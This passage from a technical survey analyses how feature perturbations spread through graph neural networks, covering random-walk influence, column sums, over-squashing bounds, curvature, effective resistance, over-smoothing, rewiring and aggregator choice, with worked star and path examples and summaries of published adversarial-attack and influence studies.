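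These networks are more elaborate than the GCN of the theorem, so they do not test it directly, but they show that a trained network can make almost no use of a node well inside its receptive field. The random-walk distribution is best treated as a first estimate of where the influence on a node comes from, which is available before any training.

### What a node takes in and what it sends out

The influence distribution describes what one target receives from all sources, which is a row of M^L. To see how a faulty or hostile node affects all targets, we need that node's column.

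With mean aggregation, every row of M^L sums to 1, because each layer only takes averages. If the learned weights are 1 and the gates are open, raising every node's feature by 1 therefore raises every representation by 1. A column sum is the total change across the graph when one node's feature rises by 1, and it can be far above or far below 1. The column sums still average 1, because a graph with n nodes has n columns and its n rows each sum to 1.

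A star graph with one hub and nine leaves shows how much the columns can differ. Each leaf is connected only to the hub. Under mean aggregation with self-edges, the hub averages ten values, its own and those of the nine leaves, so each has a weight of 0.1. A leaf averages its own value and the hub's, so each has a weight of 0.5. The table shows the effect of a unit change at one node, with all learned weights equal to 1 and all gates open.

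| Perturbed node | Layers | Change at the hub | Change at the perturbed leaf | Change at each other leaf | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 4.60 |
| One leaf | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Hub | 2 | 0.46 | – | 0.30 | 3.16 |
| One leaf | 2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

After one layer, a change at the hub has changed each of the nine leaves by 0.5 and the hub itself by 0.1, for a total of 4.6. A change at a leaf totals only 0.6. In the second layer, the hub averages its own 0.1 with the nine leaves' 0.5, which gives 0.46 because much of the original change returns from the leaves. Each leaf averages its 0.5 with the hub's 0.1, which gives 0.30. A change at one leaf can reach another leaf only through the hub, where averaging reduces it to 0.1. Averaging at the second leaf then halves it to 0.05.

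After two layers, every node in the star can affect all ten predictions, but the hub causes about four times as much total change as a leaf. The row sums don't show this difference because they are 1 for both the hub and the leaves. Sum aggregation and the GCN's weights would give different totals on the same star.

The exchange between any two nodes is lopsided too. The hub moves each leaf by 0.30, while a leaf moves the hub by only 0.06. Under mean aggregation in an undirected graph, the two directions always obey

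$$(d_v+1)\,(M^L)_{vu} = (d_u+1)\,(M^L)_{uv}$$

for any number of layers. In the star, both sides are 0.6. The node with fewer neighbours is always the more exposed of the two, because it has fewer other values to dilute the change with.

In a trained network, columns should be summed using the raw influence scores. Summing the shares I_v(u) over all targets would make a barely sensitive target count as much as a highly sensitive one. Under the theorem's assumption, the choice between shares and raw scores makes no difference, because the expected Jacobians of all targets contain the same learned weights.

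Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used column sums to choose which nodes to attack without any access to the trained model. The attack adds the same small vector to the features of each chosen node. They kept the equal-probability assumption and added another, that all nodes' labels come from one distribution and that the predicted class depends on a node only through its label. The expected change in the network's total loss from perturbing node u is then, to a first approximation,

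$$\delta_u = C \sum_v (M^L)_{vu}$$

where C is the same for every node. An attacker who knows only the graph can therefore rank the nodes by expected damage.

The prediction matched the loss well. The attack on a two-layer GCN perturbed 1% of the nodes in CiteSeer, excluding roughly the best-connected tenth. The loss rose almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, and it rose much more when nodes were chosen by column sum than by degree. Accuracy, however, fell most when nodes were chosen by degree, from 75.1% to 67.5%, compared with 69.9% for column sum and 71.3% for random choice. When the attack excluded the best-connected 30% of nodes, choosing by column sum lowered accuracy no more than choosing at random (72.9% against 72.6%).

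A column sum is the total change a node causes across the graph. Several nodes with large column sums may mostly affect the same few targets, which raises the loss there without producing new errors. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that skips the neighbours of nodes already chosen and stops counting targets those nodes already cover. It lowered accuracy to 65.1% in the first setting and 67.8% in the second, the largest drops of any method they tried on this network and dataset, even though it raised the loss the least.

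### What a derivative misses

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but real perturbations have a size. For a change δ in the features of u, the exact effect on v is

$$h_v(x_u+\delta) - h_v(x_u) = \left(\int_0^1 J_{vu}(x_u+\alpha\delta)\,d\alpha\right)\delta$$

where J_vu is the Jacobian and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). The effect depends on the average Jacobian along the way, while the influence score uses only its value at the start. The two agree as long as no gate switches. Once the change is large enough to open or close gates, some walks appear and others drop out, and the starting value can be wrong in either direction.

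This problem is common with Cora's binary features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with a single ReLU in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. When the input goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises by 1, but the derivative at 0 is 0 by the usual convention. They propose using integrated gradients instead, which average the derivatives at a series of points between a reference input and the actual one.

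To test this, they took one target node in a two-layer GCN, deleted the surrounding nodes and edges one at a time, and recorded how the probability of the predicted class changed. Plain derivatives underestimated the importance of nodes overall and gave some importance to nearly every edge, though most edges did not matter. Integrated gradients with 20 points came close to the measured effects. These comparisons were visual and covered only one target. In attacks on 100 nodes per dataset, integrated gradients did slightly better than plain derivatives, leaving 0% of the targets correctly classified on Cora and 1% on CiteSeer, compared with 4% and 6%. Plain derivatives can apparently find harmful changes even when they measure the size of an effect poorly.

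The influence score also doesn't account for the direction of a change. Suppose a node has two features, and the learned weights subtract the second from the first. If both features rise by 1, the effects cancel and no change reaches any target. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the effect is twice that of changing one alone. The score counts both derivatives as positive, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Training makes the network far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. An attacker looks for the most sensitive directions, while an accidental error is more likely to fall largely in directions that don't affect the output.

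The score also treats all outputs alike, so a change that raises all of a target's logits equally counts in full even though it leaves the prediction unchanged. Bianchi measures influence on a single number that fits the task, such as the margin between classes, by taking the length of that number's gradient with respect to the source's features. To a first approximation, a small feature change can move the margin by at most that length times the size of the change. For features that take only discrete values, Bianchi instead replaces the source's input with another permitted value and measures how far the margin moves.

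### Deleting a node and rerunning the model

Deleting a node and running the trained network again also measures a finite change. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, define the influence of node r as

$$F(r) = \sum_{i \neq r} \left\lVert\, g(G)_i - g(G_{-r})_i \,\right\rVert_1$$

g(G)_i is the vector of class probabilities that the network g predicts for node i, and G_−r is the graph with node r deleted. The bars denote the sum of absolute differences over the classes. The network keeps its learned weights when r is deleted. Like a column sum, F(r) measures one node's total effect on the others.

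The effect of deleting a node can differ greatly from the effect of changing its features. In the star with mean aggregation, suppose every node has the feature 1. Each leaf averages its own 1 with the hub's 1. If the hub is deleted, each leaf averages only its own value, which still gives 1, so the hub's removal influence is zero. But a unit change in the hub's feature would move each of the nine leaves by 0.5 in the first layer. Removal influence measures how much the current predictions depend on a node being present, so a node that agrees with its neighbours scores low even if false features at that node could do a lot of harm.

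Computing exact removal scores for a whole graph requires running the network once per node. For a GCN, this took 41 seconds on Cora and about 9 hours on Arxiv, the graph of 169,000 papers. For an attention network, it took about 41 hours on Arxiv. Li and colleagues therefore developed NORA, an approximation that needs one forward pass and one backward pass for all nodes together.

NORA starts from three consequences of a removal. The neighbours no longer receive the node's message, the weights on their remaining edges change, and their altered representations then affect nodes further out. To estimate the first and third, it adds up the class probabilities of all nodes in a vector f and computes the derivative of f with respect to each node's representation at each layer. Because f is a sum over all targets, this derivative is a column sum of the Jacobian, and a single backward pass yields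 it for every node. Multiplying it by the representation itself estimates the effect of setting that representation to zero. The full formula is

$$F(r) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} c_r^{\,L-1-i}\, \frac{d_r}{d_r+\beta} \left\lVert \left(f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_r^{(i)}}\right)\circ h_r^{(i)} \right\rVert_p + k\,T_r$$

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the norm is usually the sum of absolute values. The factor with β excludes the node's effect on its own prediction, and c_r is a correction slightly below 1. T_r estimates the change in the neighbours' edge weights using only node degrees, and k sets how much this estimate counts.

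The derivation is rough in several steps. It treats all nodes as having the same degree, representation and gradient. It also assumes that a removal shifts the other nodes' probabilities in the same direction. Opposite shifts would cancel in f, but both would count in F(r).

The approximation still works well. The table shows its correlation with the exact scores in node classification. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match. GraphSAGE here uses mean aggregation, and GCNII is a variant of the GCN designed for many layers.

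| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Attention network | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GCNII | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The correlations were 0.95 and 0.85 on two Twitter networks, where the task was to predict users' political leaning. The best competing method learns a number between 0 and 1 for each node and uses it to scale down that node's messages. It beat NORA in a few cases, including on one of the Twitter networks, but usually did worse.

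A version of NORA that uses only the degree-based term did almost as well as the full method in some cases. For the GCN, it reached 0.93 on PubMed, the same as the full method, and 0.95 on Arxiv. For the attention network on Arxiv, the gradient term alone reached only 0.15, and the degree-based term accounted for all of the full method's 0.91. On these graphs, then, much of the effect of removing a node depends on its position, as one would expect from the column sums of M^L.

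A few hubs with very large scores can dominate a correlation, so even a value of 0.9 can hide poor estimates for ordinary nodes. NORA also gives one total per node and does not show which targets change. It runs in less than a minute even on Arxiv, but it has several constants to tune, and Li and colleagues tuned them on exact scores for 10% of the nodes. At the rate of their full run, computing those scores would take about four hours for the attention network. Reusing constants from another graph would avoid this step, but the loss of accuracy is unknown.

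The exact removal scores are fairly stable across models. Scores from GCNs with different representation lengths correlated at above 0.99 on all four citation networks. The average correlation between different types of model ranged from 0.82 on CiteSeer to 0.96 on Arxiv. A ranking of nodes by influence therefore carries over reasonably well to another type of model, though less reliably on the smaller graphs. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) has since used NORA to estimate the influence of edges, as part of a method for removing the effect of selected data from a trained model.

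## How depth and the shape of the graph alter the spread

### A ceiling on what arrives

The random-walk theorem uses the entry of M^L for a target v and a perturbed node u to estimate u's share of the influence on v. The same entry also sets a ceiling on the influence itself, without any assumption about which gates are open. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proved this for nodes exactly as many hops apart as the network has layers. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended it to any number of layers and to representations of any length. The bound has the form

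$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; g^L\,(M^L)_{vu}$$

The number g is a layer's gain, an upper limit on how much its learned weights and activation function can enlarge a change. Di Giovanni and colleagues set g = c·w·p, where c is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for the ReLU), w is the largest weight in any of the matrices, and p is the length of the representations. The bound follows from the sum over walks. Opening every gate and raising every weight to the largest can only increase the total, so each walk contributes at most g^L times the product of its edge weights.

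Because the bound holds at every input, it covers large changes as well as infinitesimal ones. But it is informative only when it is small, because it then guarantees that little of the change arrives. The formula for g also greatly overestimates how much a change grows. With representations of length 64 and a largest weight of 0.1, g is 6.4, which allows a change to grow about 10,700-fold over five layers. Much of that growth never happens, because real weights differ in size and sign.

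The other factor, (M^L)_vu, depends only on the graph and the number of layers. Suppose a five-layer network uses mean aggregation with self-edges and has a gain of 1, and two nodes are five hops apart. On a long path, every node averages three values, its own and those of its two neighbours, so each hop passes on a third of the change. Only one five-step walk connects the two nodes, and its weight is (1/3)^5 = 1/243.

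In a binary tree, most nodes average four values: their own, their parent's and their two children's. The root has no parent, so it averages three. A change that travels five hops from a leaf to the root is divided by four at each of the four nodes in between and by three at the root, which leaves 1/768 of it. The tree has 32 leaves at that distance, and together they contribute only 4% of the root's value. Topping and colleagues give a slower decay for the same tree, with 1/162 left after five hops, which is the value for a mean without self-edges.

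Uri Alon and Eran Yahav named this loss of sensitivity over-squashing. The number of nodes in a receptive field can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the vector that summarises them has a fixed length.

A gain of 3 would cancel the decay on the path, since 3^5/243 = 1, but the gain multiplies every walk, including the short ones. The table shows how much a unit change on a long path moves nodes at different distances after five layers.

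| Hops from the perturbed node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Gain of 3 | 51 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

With the higher gain, the full change reaches the node five hops away, but the nearest neighbours receive 45 times as much. Di Giovanni and colleagues likewise argue that larger weights and longer representations raise sensitivity everywhere but leave distant nodes at the same relative disadvantage.

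The table also shows that most of a change stays well within the hop limit. Walks on a path often double back or stay in place, so after L layers their typical distance from the start is only about √(2L/3) hops, which is 1.8 hops for 5 layers and 8 hops for 100.

### Bridges, cores and fringes

How much one node affects another depends on the shape of the graph as well as the number of hops between them. Suppose a single edge, the bridge, joins two groups of ten nodes, and within each group every node has an edge to every other. A change at an ordinary node in the first group must pass through both ends of the bridge to reach an ordinary node in the second, three hops away. The bridge's end nodes average 11 values each and the target averages 10, so after three layers 1/1,210 of the change arrives. Other nodes in the first group have moved by about 1/10 of the change. On a long path, 1/27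 of a change reaches a node three hops away, about 45 times as much as across the bridge.

Topping and colleagues use a number called curvature to find such bridges. For an edge that belongs to no triangle or cycle of four edges, and whose ends both have other neighbours, it is

$$\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) = \frac{2}{d_i} + \frac{2}{d_j} - 2$$

Triangles and four-cycles raise an edge's curvature because they provide short ways around the edge. The curvature is positive in a fully connected graph, 0 in a grid, −2/3 for an inner edge of a binary tree, and −1.6 for the bridge between the two groups. Topping and colleagues proved that if an edge's curvature is at most −2 + δ, for a small enough δ, then more than 1/δ nodes two hops from one end of the edge have an average sensitivity to that end below g²δ^(1/4).

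The theorem confirms that edges with strongly negative curvature obstruct a change, but it is of little use for ordinary graphs. It doesn't apply to the bridge in the example, where δ would be 0.4, because it requires δ to be below 0.32. For the theorem to guarantee an average sensitivity below a tenth of g², δ must be 0.0001, which means at least 40,000 neighbours for each end of the edge if both have equal degree. Curvature is therefore more useful for locating bottlenecks than for calculating how much of a change gets through them.

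Well-connected regions have the opposite effect. According to Xu and colleagues, influence in the dense core of a social network evens out after a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes in the core. A core of a million nodes therefore needs only about twice as many layers as a similar one of a thousand. On a path, walks cover a distance proportional to the square root of the number of layers, so doubling the path's length quadruples the layers needed.

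One graph can contain both kinds of region. Xu and colleagues followed random walks on part of the Google Plus social network. Walks that started in the core could soon be at almost any node, while walks that started in a tree-like fringe stayed among a small fraction of the nodes until, after five steps, they reached the core and spread quickly. So with the same number of layers, a false feature in the core makes a small difference to many nodes, and one in the fringe makes a larger difference to a few.

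Di Giovanni and colleagues tested how a graph's shape affects trained networks. One node carried one of five labels, another had to output it, and the network had as many layers as there were hops between them. The graphs were rings with the two nodes on opposite sides, rings with extra crossing edges that left the distance unchanged, and paths that led into a fully connected group. The paths into a group were consistently the hardest, and the rings with crossing edges were the easiest. At some distances, networks did no better than chance on one shape but copied the label perfectly on another.

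The walk weights are consistent with the difference between the ring and the path into a group. For ten hops with mean aggregation, the weight is about 1/29,500 on the ring, which has two routes. It is about 1/590,000 on the path into a group, where the final two nodes average the incoming change with values from the whole group. Longer representations helped the GCN copy over greater distances on all three shapes, as the bound would suggest, but didn't remove the differences between them.

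### Effective resistance

A hop count describes only the shortest route between two nodes. Effective resistance accounts for every route by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a one-ohm resistor. It is the voltage between two nodes when one ampere enters at the first and leaves at the second. If a single path connects the nodes, the resistance equals the number of hops. If k routes that share no edges connect them, and none is longer than ℓ hops, the resistance is at most ℓ/k. For example, one six-hop route gives a resistance of 6, while three separate six-hop routes give at most 2.

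Effective resistance also gives the expected number of steps a random walk takes from u to v and back, which is 2m times the resistance between them, where m is the number of edges in the graph. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (Black, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares resistance with curvature using two edges that both have a curvature of −6/5 but have resistances of 1 and 3/5. The first edge is the only connection between its two sides, while the second has alternative routes further away, which curvature does not capture because it is purely local.

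Black and colleagues connect resistance to message passing through a sum over all numbers of layers:

$$R_{uv} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{(\hat{A}^k)_{uu}}{d_u} + \frac{(\hat{A}^k)_{vv}}{d_v} - \frac{2(\hat{A}^k)_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right)$$

Here Â is the GCN's propagation matrix without self-edges, and the graph must not be bipartite. The first two terms measure how much of its own signal each node still has after k layers, and the third measures how much the nodes have exchanged. A low resistance means they exchange nearly as much as they keep. Di Giovanni and colleagues independently reached a similar result, using the equal-probability assumption of the random-walk theorem. In the copying task, resistance predicts the order of difficulty of the three shapes, even though the hop count was the same for all three.

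Resistance is still a poor guide to how much of a change arrives after a few layers. In the graph with two groups of ten, the resistance between ordinary nodes on opposite sides of the bridge is 1.4. Between nodes three hops apart on a path, it is 3. Going by resistance, more of a change should cross the bridge, but after three layers the path passes on 45 times as much. One reason is that the sum used to calculate resistance includes exchanges at depths the network never reaches. Another is that nodes in a dense group keep little of their own signal, which lowers the resistance without helping a change cross the bridge.

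Black and colleagues also derived an upper bound on sensitivity that falls as resistance rises. The bound subtracts resistance from a term that grows with the number of layers, so resistance matters less in deeper networks. For a known network of fixed depth, the entries of M^L give a better estimate of sensitivity. Resistance is more useful for comparing pairs of nodes with similar degrees within one graph when the number of layers is large or undecided.

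### Very deep networks

At first, adding layers beyond the distance between two nodes increases the share of a change that reaches one from the other, because more walks connect them. On a long path with a gain of 1, the share that arrives five hops away rises from 0.004 after five layers to 0.025 after ten.

If the graph is connected, mean aggregation eventually spreads the change evenly:

$$(M^L)_{vu} \;\to\; \frac{d_u+1}{\sum_w (d_w+1)} \qquad \text{as } L \to \infty$$

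With a gain of 1 and open gates, a change at u eventually moves every node by the same amount, which is proportional to u's degree plus one. This proportion follows from the rule (d_v + 1)(M^L)_vu = (d_u + 1)(M^L)_uv. Once all targets give the same weight to a given source, the rule holds only if those weights are proportional to the sources' degrees plus one.

*Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (Epping, René et al., 2024) reports that the largest degree in Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, is 168. If the whole graph were connected, a unit change at the paper with that degree would, in the limit of many layers, move every paper by 0.013, for a total of about 34. A unit change at a paper of average degree would move every paper by 0.0004, for a total of about 1. With the GCN's weights, the effect of a change at node u on node v instead approaches √((d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)) divided by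 the sum of d + 1 over all nodes, so well-connected targets move more than others.

In the same limit, averaging gives all nodes the same representation whatever their features were, which is called over-smoothing. All nodes then have the same logits and margin, so a change flips either every prediction or none. Such a network would be useless as a classifier, but it shows that extra averaging tends to make a change affect more nodes, and each by less.

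Depending on the gain, a change may vanish instead of spreading evenly. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every layer shrinks its input by at least some fixed fraction, all representations converge to zero, and so does the effect of a change at any node. The result assumes no added constants and an activation function that maps zero to zero, such as ReLU. At random starting weights, a GCN shrinks most patterns of change more than an ordinary network does, because both the weight matrices and the averaging reduce them.

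Arroyo and colleagues argue that this shrinkage, rather than the usual explanation of averaging, causes over-smoothing in practice. The two explanations are compatible, because the edge weights determine how a change is distributed and the gain determines whether its overall size grows or shrinks. On the long path, a gain of 0.8 leaves 0.0013 of the change at five hops after five layers, 0.0026 after ten and 0.0005 after twenty. The extra walks increase this share at first, but the repeated shrinkage then outweighs them. Di Giovanni and colleagues expected such an intermediate stage but also conjectured that, beyond some distance, no number of layers would be enough.

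### Designs that preserve differences between nodes

A residual connection adds a node's previous representation to its new one. If the learned weights are 1 and the gates are open, each layer then multiplies the representations by I + M instead of M, where I is the identity matrix. On the long path, 1/243 of a change still arrives five hops away after five layers, because a walk that covers five hops in five steps must move at every step. But nearby nodes receive much more than before, so the distant node's share of the influence falls from 1/243 to 1/7,776. The random walk that Xu and colleagues matched to such networks has an extra probability of staying at the same node, so it approaches the same even distribution more slowly.

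The jumping knowledge network of Xu and colleagues carries the representations from all layers directly to the output, where it concatenates them, takes the largest value in each coordinate, or computes a weighted average with weights that can differ from node to node. A node in a dense core can rely on early layers, before averaging has blurred local detail, while one in a sparse region can use later ones. However, the direct connections also let errors in early layers reach the output before further averaging dilutes them. On the path, a neighbour's false feature makes up a third of a node's first-layer average but only 19% after five layers, and the output can use either layer.

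Epping and colleagues instead change the random weights that training starts from. Starting with identical representations at all nodes, they calculate whether a small difference between nodes would shrink or grow from one layer to the next. If the largest growth factor λ is below 1, differences fade by a factor of e (about 2.7) every −1/ln λ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. If the starting weights vary enough, λ exceeds 1, and differences grow until the activation function, which levels off for large inputs, stops the growth. Earlier proofs that GCNs must over-smooth covered only weights too small for this to happen.

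The theory holds exactly only for infinitely long representations, but simulated networks with representations of length 200 followed it closely. On small artificial graphs with two communities, networks with λ above 1 still did better than chance after more than a thousand layers. By then they had lost the original features and were using only the graph's structure. Near λ = 1, both features and structure remained useful. On Cora, an infinitely wide network with λ just above 1 improved up to 100 layers and matched the accuracy Kipf and Welling reported for their GCN.

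Those 100 layers do far less mixing than 100 layers of ordinary mean aggregation would. Epping and colleagues used an averaging rule in which each neighbour's weight is 0.9 divided by the largest degree in the graph, or about 0.005 in Cora. A random walker following these weights would move to another node about twice in 100 steps. Under ordinary mean aggregation, a walker at nodes of average degree would move twice in two or three steps. Epping and colleagues suspect that their rule is part of the reason so many layers are needed. The Cora result shows that depth need not erase the differences between nodes, but it isn't evidence that a change travels 100 hops.

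Arroyo and colleagues preserve signals with an update based on models for sequences:

$$H^{(k+1)} = \Lambda H^{(k)} + B\,F(H^{(k)})$$

The matrix Λ sets how much of the old representation each layer keeps, and B sets how much it adds from the output of F, which can be any message-passing layer. When the eigenvalues of Λ were close to 1, the old representation faded very little, and accuracy on Cora no longer fell as layers were added. On the task of copying a label across a ring, the network did best only when each layer could also collect messages from several hops away.

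Results on other tasks were mixed. In predicting the functions of peptides, the full design reached an average precision of 72.1, compared with 60.9 for a plain GCN. Moving the eigenvalues away from 1 lowered the design's precision to 61.4. But in predicting structural properties of the same peptides, moving them away from 1 slightly reduced the error. A design that carries signals further doesn't help if the task can be solved with nearby information.

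### How far trained networks reach

Bamberger and colleagues call their influence-weighted average distance the normalised range of a network. A second version of the range uses the raw influence scores instead of the shares:

$$\rho_v = \sum_u I(v,u)\,d(v,u)$$

For linear maps with one feature per node, each version is the only measure that satisfies a short list of requirements. One requirement is that a node depending on a single source r hops away, with a weight of 1, should have a range of r. The versions differ when many sources matter. If a node depends on ten neighbours with a weight of 1 each, the raw range is 10 and the normalised range is 1. The raw version is closer to the node's total exposure, while the normalised version shows where that exposure comes from. The distance d can be effective resistance instead of hops.

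A network's range can be much shorter than its number of layers. Bamberger and colleagues calculated a normalised range of only 1.33 for a task that applied the GCN's averaging five times on a line of nodes. The ranges of trained networks approached this value when the networks had enough layers to solve the task.

The image and peptide tasks on which they tracked the range during training come from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, which other researchers assembled in 2022 to test whether networks can use distant information. Its designers judged the tasks by the size of the graphs and by knowledge of the subject.

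| Task | Range of message-passing networks | Range of networks with attention over all nodes | Did a longer range go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying image regions | 2–3 hops | About 10 hops | Yes |
| Predicting peptide functions | About 1 hop | Longer | No |
| Predicting peptide structure | About 1 hop | Longer | No |

The peptide results explain why preserving distant signals might bring no benefit on the structural task. They leave open whether it helps in predicting peptide functions, where the network of Arroyo and colleagues did much better than a GCN. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that such improvements may come more from how the networks pass on information than from how far it travels. Their measure also stops before the nodes are pooled into one prediction for the molecule, so it leaves out effects that spread through pooling.

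Experiments on Cora are more relevant to node classification. Bamberger and colleagues treated Cora as a known short-range task and found that graph transformers can learn a short range on it. Attention over all nodes lets a change at any node affect every prediction, but training can still make each prediction sensitive almost entirely to nearby nodes.

City-Networks, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides graphs with much greater distances. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) describes the data as the road networks of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London. The two most distant nodes in such a graph are typically between 100 and more than 400 hops apart. Training and testing use the same graph, so the benchmark measures how well information moves through one large graph. Liang and colleagues also designed a measure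 of range for the benchmark, which Bamberger and colleagues identify as a special case of their own measure. Along a single route of 100 hops, 100 layers of mean aggregation with a gain of 1 would pass on only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of a change. Carrying a change across a city therefore takes many parallel routes, many more layers than hops, or a different design.

### Rewiring

Rewiring changes the edges along which the network passes messages, usually by adding some that bypass a bottleneck. Topping and colleagues add edges around those with the most negative curvature. Black and colleagues add the edges that most reduce the total effective resistance over all pairs of nodes. Adding an edge never raises this total. In their tests, this method did better than the curvature-based one and about as well as one that targets the weakest division of the graph into two parts. *Mitigating Over-squashing without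 Rewiring* (2026) builds on their bound but, as its title indicates, aims to keep the original edges.

Better accuracy after rewiring doesn't prove that distant information helped, because new edges also change how much averaging takes place. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, therefore measured over-squashing in each graph before and after rewiring. Ignoring activation functions and learned weights, they calculated each source node's share of all the walks that end at a target node. They then fitted a rate at which that share falls as the number of layers grows from the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes) to almost twice that.

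Most datasets for classifying whole graphs showed substantial over-squashing, and rewiring reduced it. Datasets for classifying nodes showed little, and rewiring often increased it. Changes in accuracy there were unrelated to changes in over-squashing. Of the five rewiring methods, DIGL, which adds edges by simulating diffusion over the graph, reduced over-squashing the most. This seems to conflict with Topping and colleagues' argument that diffusion may fail to remove bottlenecks, but they judged a graph by how easily it divides into two parts rather than by the decay of walk shares.

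Despite the low values for node classification, a change doesn't necessarily spread widely in the usual networks. The measurements start at a depth where every node can reach every other, whereas a GCN for Cora typically has two layers, so the hop limit alone excludes most of the graph. The measure can also miss over-squashing between distant nodes, because a rise in a distant node's share of the walks counts as no over-squashing, even if that share starts near zero. On a path of 11 nodes with self-edges, one ten-step walk leads from one end to the other, while 11 eleven-step walks do. The extra step at most triples the total number of walks that end at a node, so the distant node's share rises.

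Extra edges can also bring on over-smoothing. In *Effective Resistance Rewiring*, Miquel-Oliver, Gil-Sorribes and colleagues (2026) repeatedly connect the two nodes with the highest resistance between them and remove the edge with the lowest, as long as the graph stays connected. They tested rewiring budgets of 1% to 15% on Cora, CiteSeer and two small networks of web pages where linked pages often belong to different classes. Signals travelled better, but in deep models the representations of different nodes became alike sooner.

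PairNorm, a normalisation step that helps reduce over-smoothing, made this trade-off less severe. It subtracts the average representation of all nodes and rescales the result by the spread of the representations across the whole graph. Like batch normalisation computed from current data, it removes the hop limit, because a change at one node can affect every other node in a single layer.

### Whether better paths for signals carry more damage

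A false feature follows the same walks as a true one, so whatever carries signals further presumably carries damage further too. Di Giovanni and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave one node in a graph a nonzero feature vector, set all other features to zero and measured how far the signal travelled. Across four collections of molecule and protein graphs and four kinds of network, the signal went further in graphs with a lower total effective resistance. However, the networks had random weights and made no predictions, and the measure did not capture how strong the signal was when it arrived.

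Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2023), in *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, deleted one node within two hops of a target in a protein graph and measured how far the target's third-layer representation moved in trained networks. The movement correlated strongly with the number of three-step walks from the target that the deletion removed, weighted by degree for the GCN. Deleting a node on many walks therefore changes the target's representation more, at least over short distances.

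None of these studies attacked a network before and after improving its connections and counted the wrong predictions, so the claim that better signal paths lead to more errors is an inference. It holds for some improvements more than others. Under mean aggregation, a new edge reduces the weight of the old ones. If the new edge joins two nodes that were five hops apart on a path, the weight each gives the other in one layer rises from zero to 1/4, while the weight it gives each old neighbour falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The rewiring therefore exposes each node more to a distant fault and less to a nearby one.

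Adding layers spreads a change over more nodes but doesn't necessarily increase its total effect. Under mean aggregation, the total effect of a change at a node of average degree approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, which is also the average total effect across all nodes after one layer. If each target moves by less than its margin, a wider spread could cause fewer errors than a concentrated one.

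A higher gain enlarges every change, but it can enlarge the margins too. In an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms, tripling all the weight matrices multiplies each logit, margin and arriving change by 3^L, so predictions for both the original and the perturbed input stay the same. A higher gain makes a prediction easier to flip when it enlarges the change more than the margin. The starting weights used by Epping and colleagues might do this, because their activation function limits large values while small differences keep growing. However, they compared different nodes in the same graph rather than the same graph with and without a false feature.

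## How different aggregators pass on or absorb a change

The calculations so far have mostly used the mean or the GCN's weights, which give each neighbour a share that depends only on the graph. Other aggregators can respond very differently to the same change. Suppose a node merges five single-number messages, its own and those of four neighbours, with values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The table shows the effect of changing one neighbour's message from 1 to 7 or 101.

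| Aggregator | Original result | 1 becomes 7 | 1 becomes 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5.2 | 24 |
| Sum | 20 | 26 | 120 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 101 |
| Median | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The mean passes on a fifth of either change, and the sum passes on all of it. The maximum absorbs the smaller change but passes on most of the larger one. The median moves by 3 in both cases because it depends only on the middle value.

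### Sums, means and degrees

With sum aggregation, every walk from the perturbed node to a target counts in full. If the learned weights are 1 and the gates are open, the change at the target is the number of walks times the original change. On the star with one hub and nine leaves, a unit change at the hub raises all ten nodes by 1 in the first layer. In the second layer, the hub sums these ten changes and rises by 10, while each leaf adds the hub's change to its own and rises by 2, for a total of 28. A unit change at one leaf produces a total of 12, with 2 at the hub, 2 at the leaf itself and 1 at each of the other eight leaves.

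| Aggregator | Total after two layers, change at the hub | Total after two layers, change at one leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| GCN's weights | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Sum | 28 | 12 |
| Maximum | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

As with a higher gain, these larger totals don't necessarily lead to more wrong predictions. If every feature in the star is 1, the hub's representation after two layers is 28. Changing one leaf's feature by 1 changes the hub's representation by 2, or 7%, close to the 6% change with mean aggregation.

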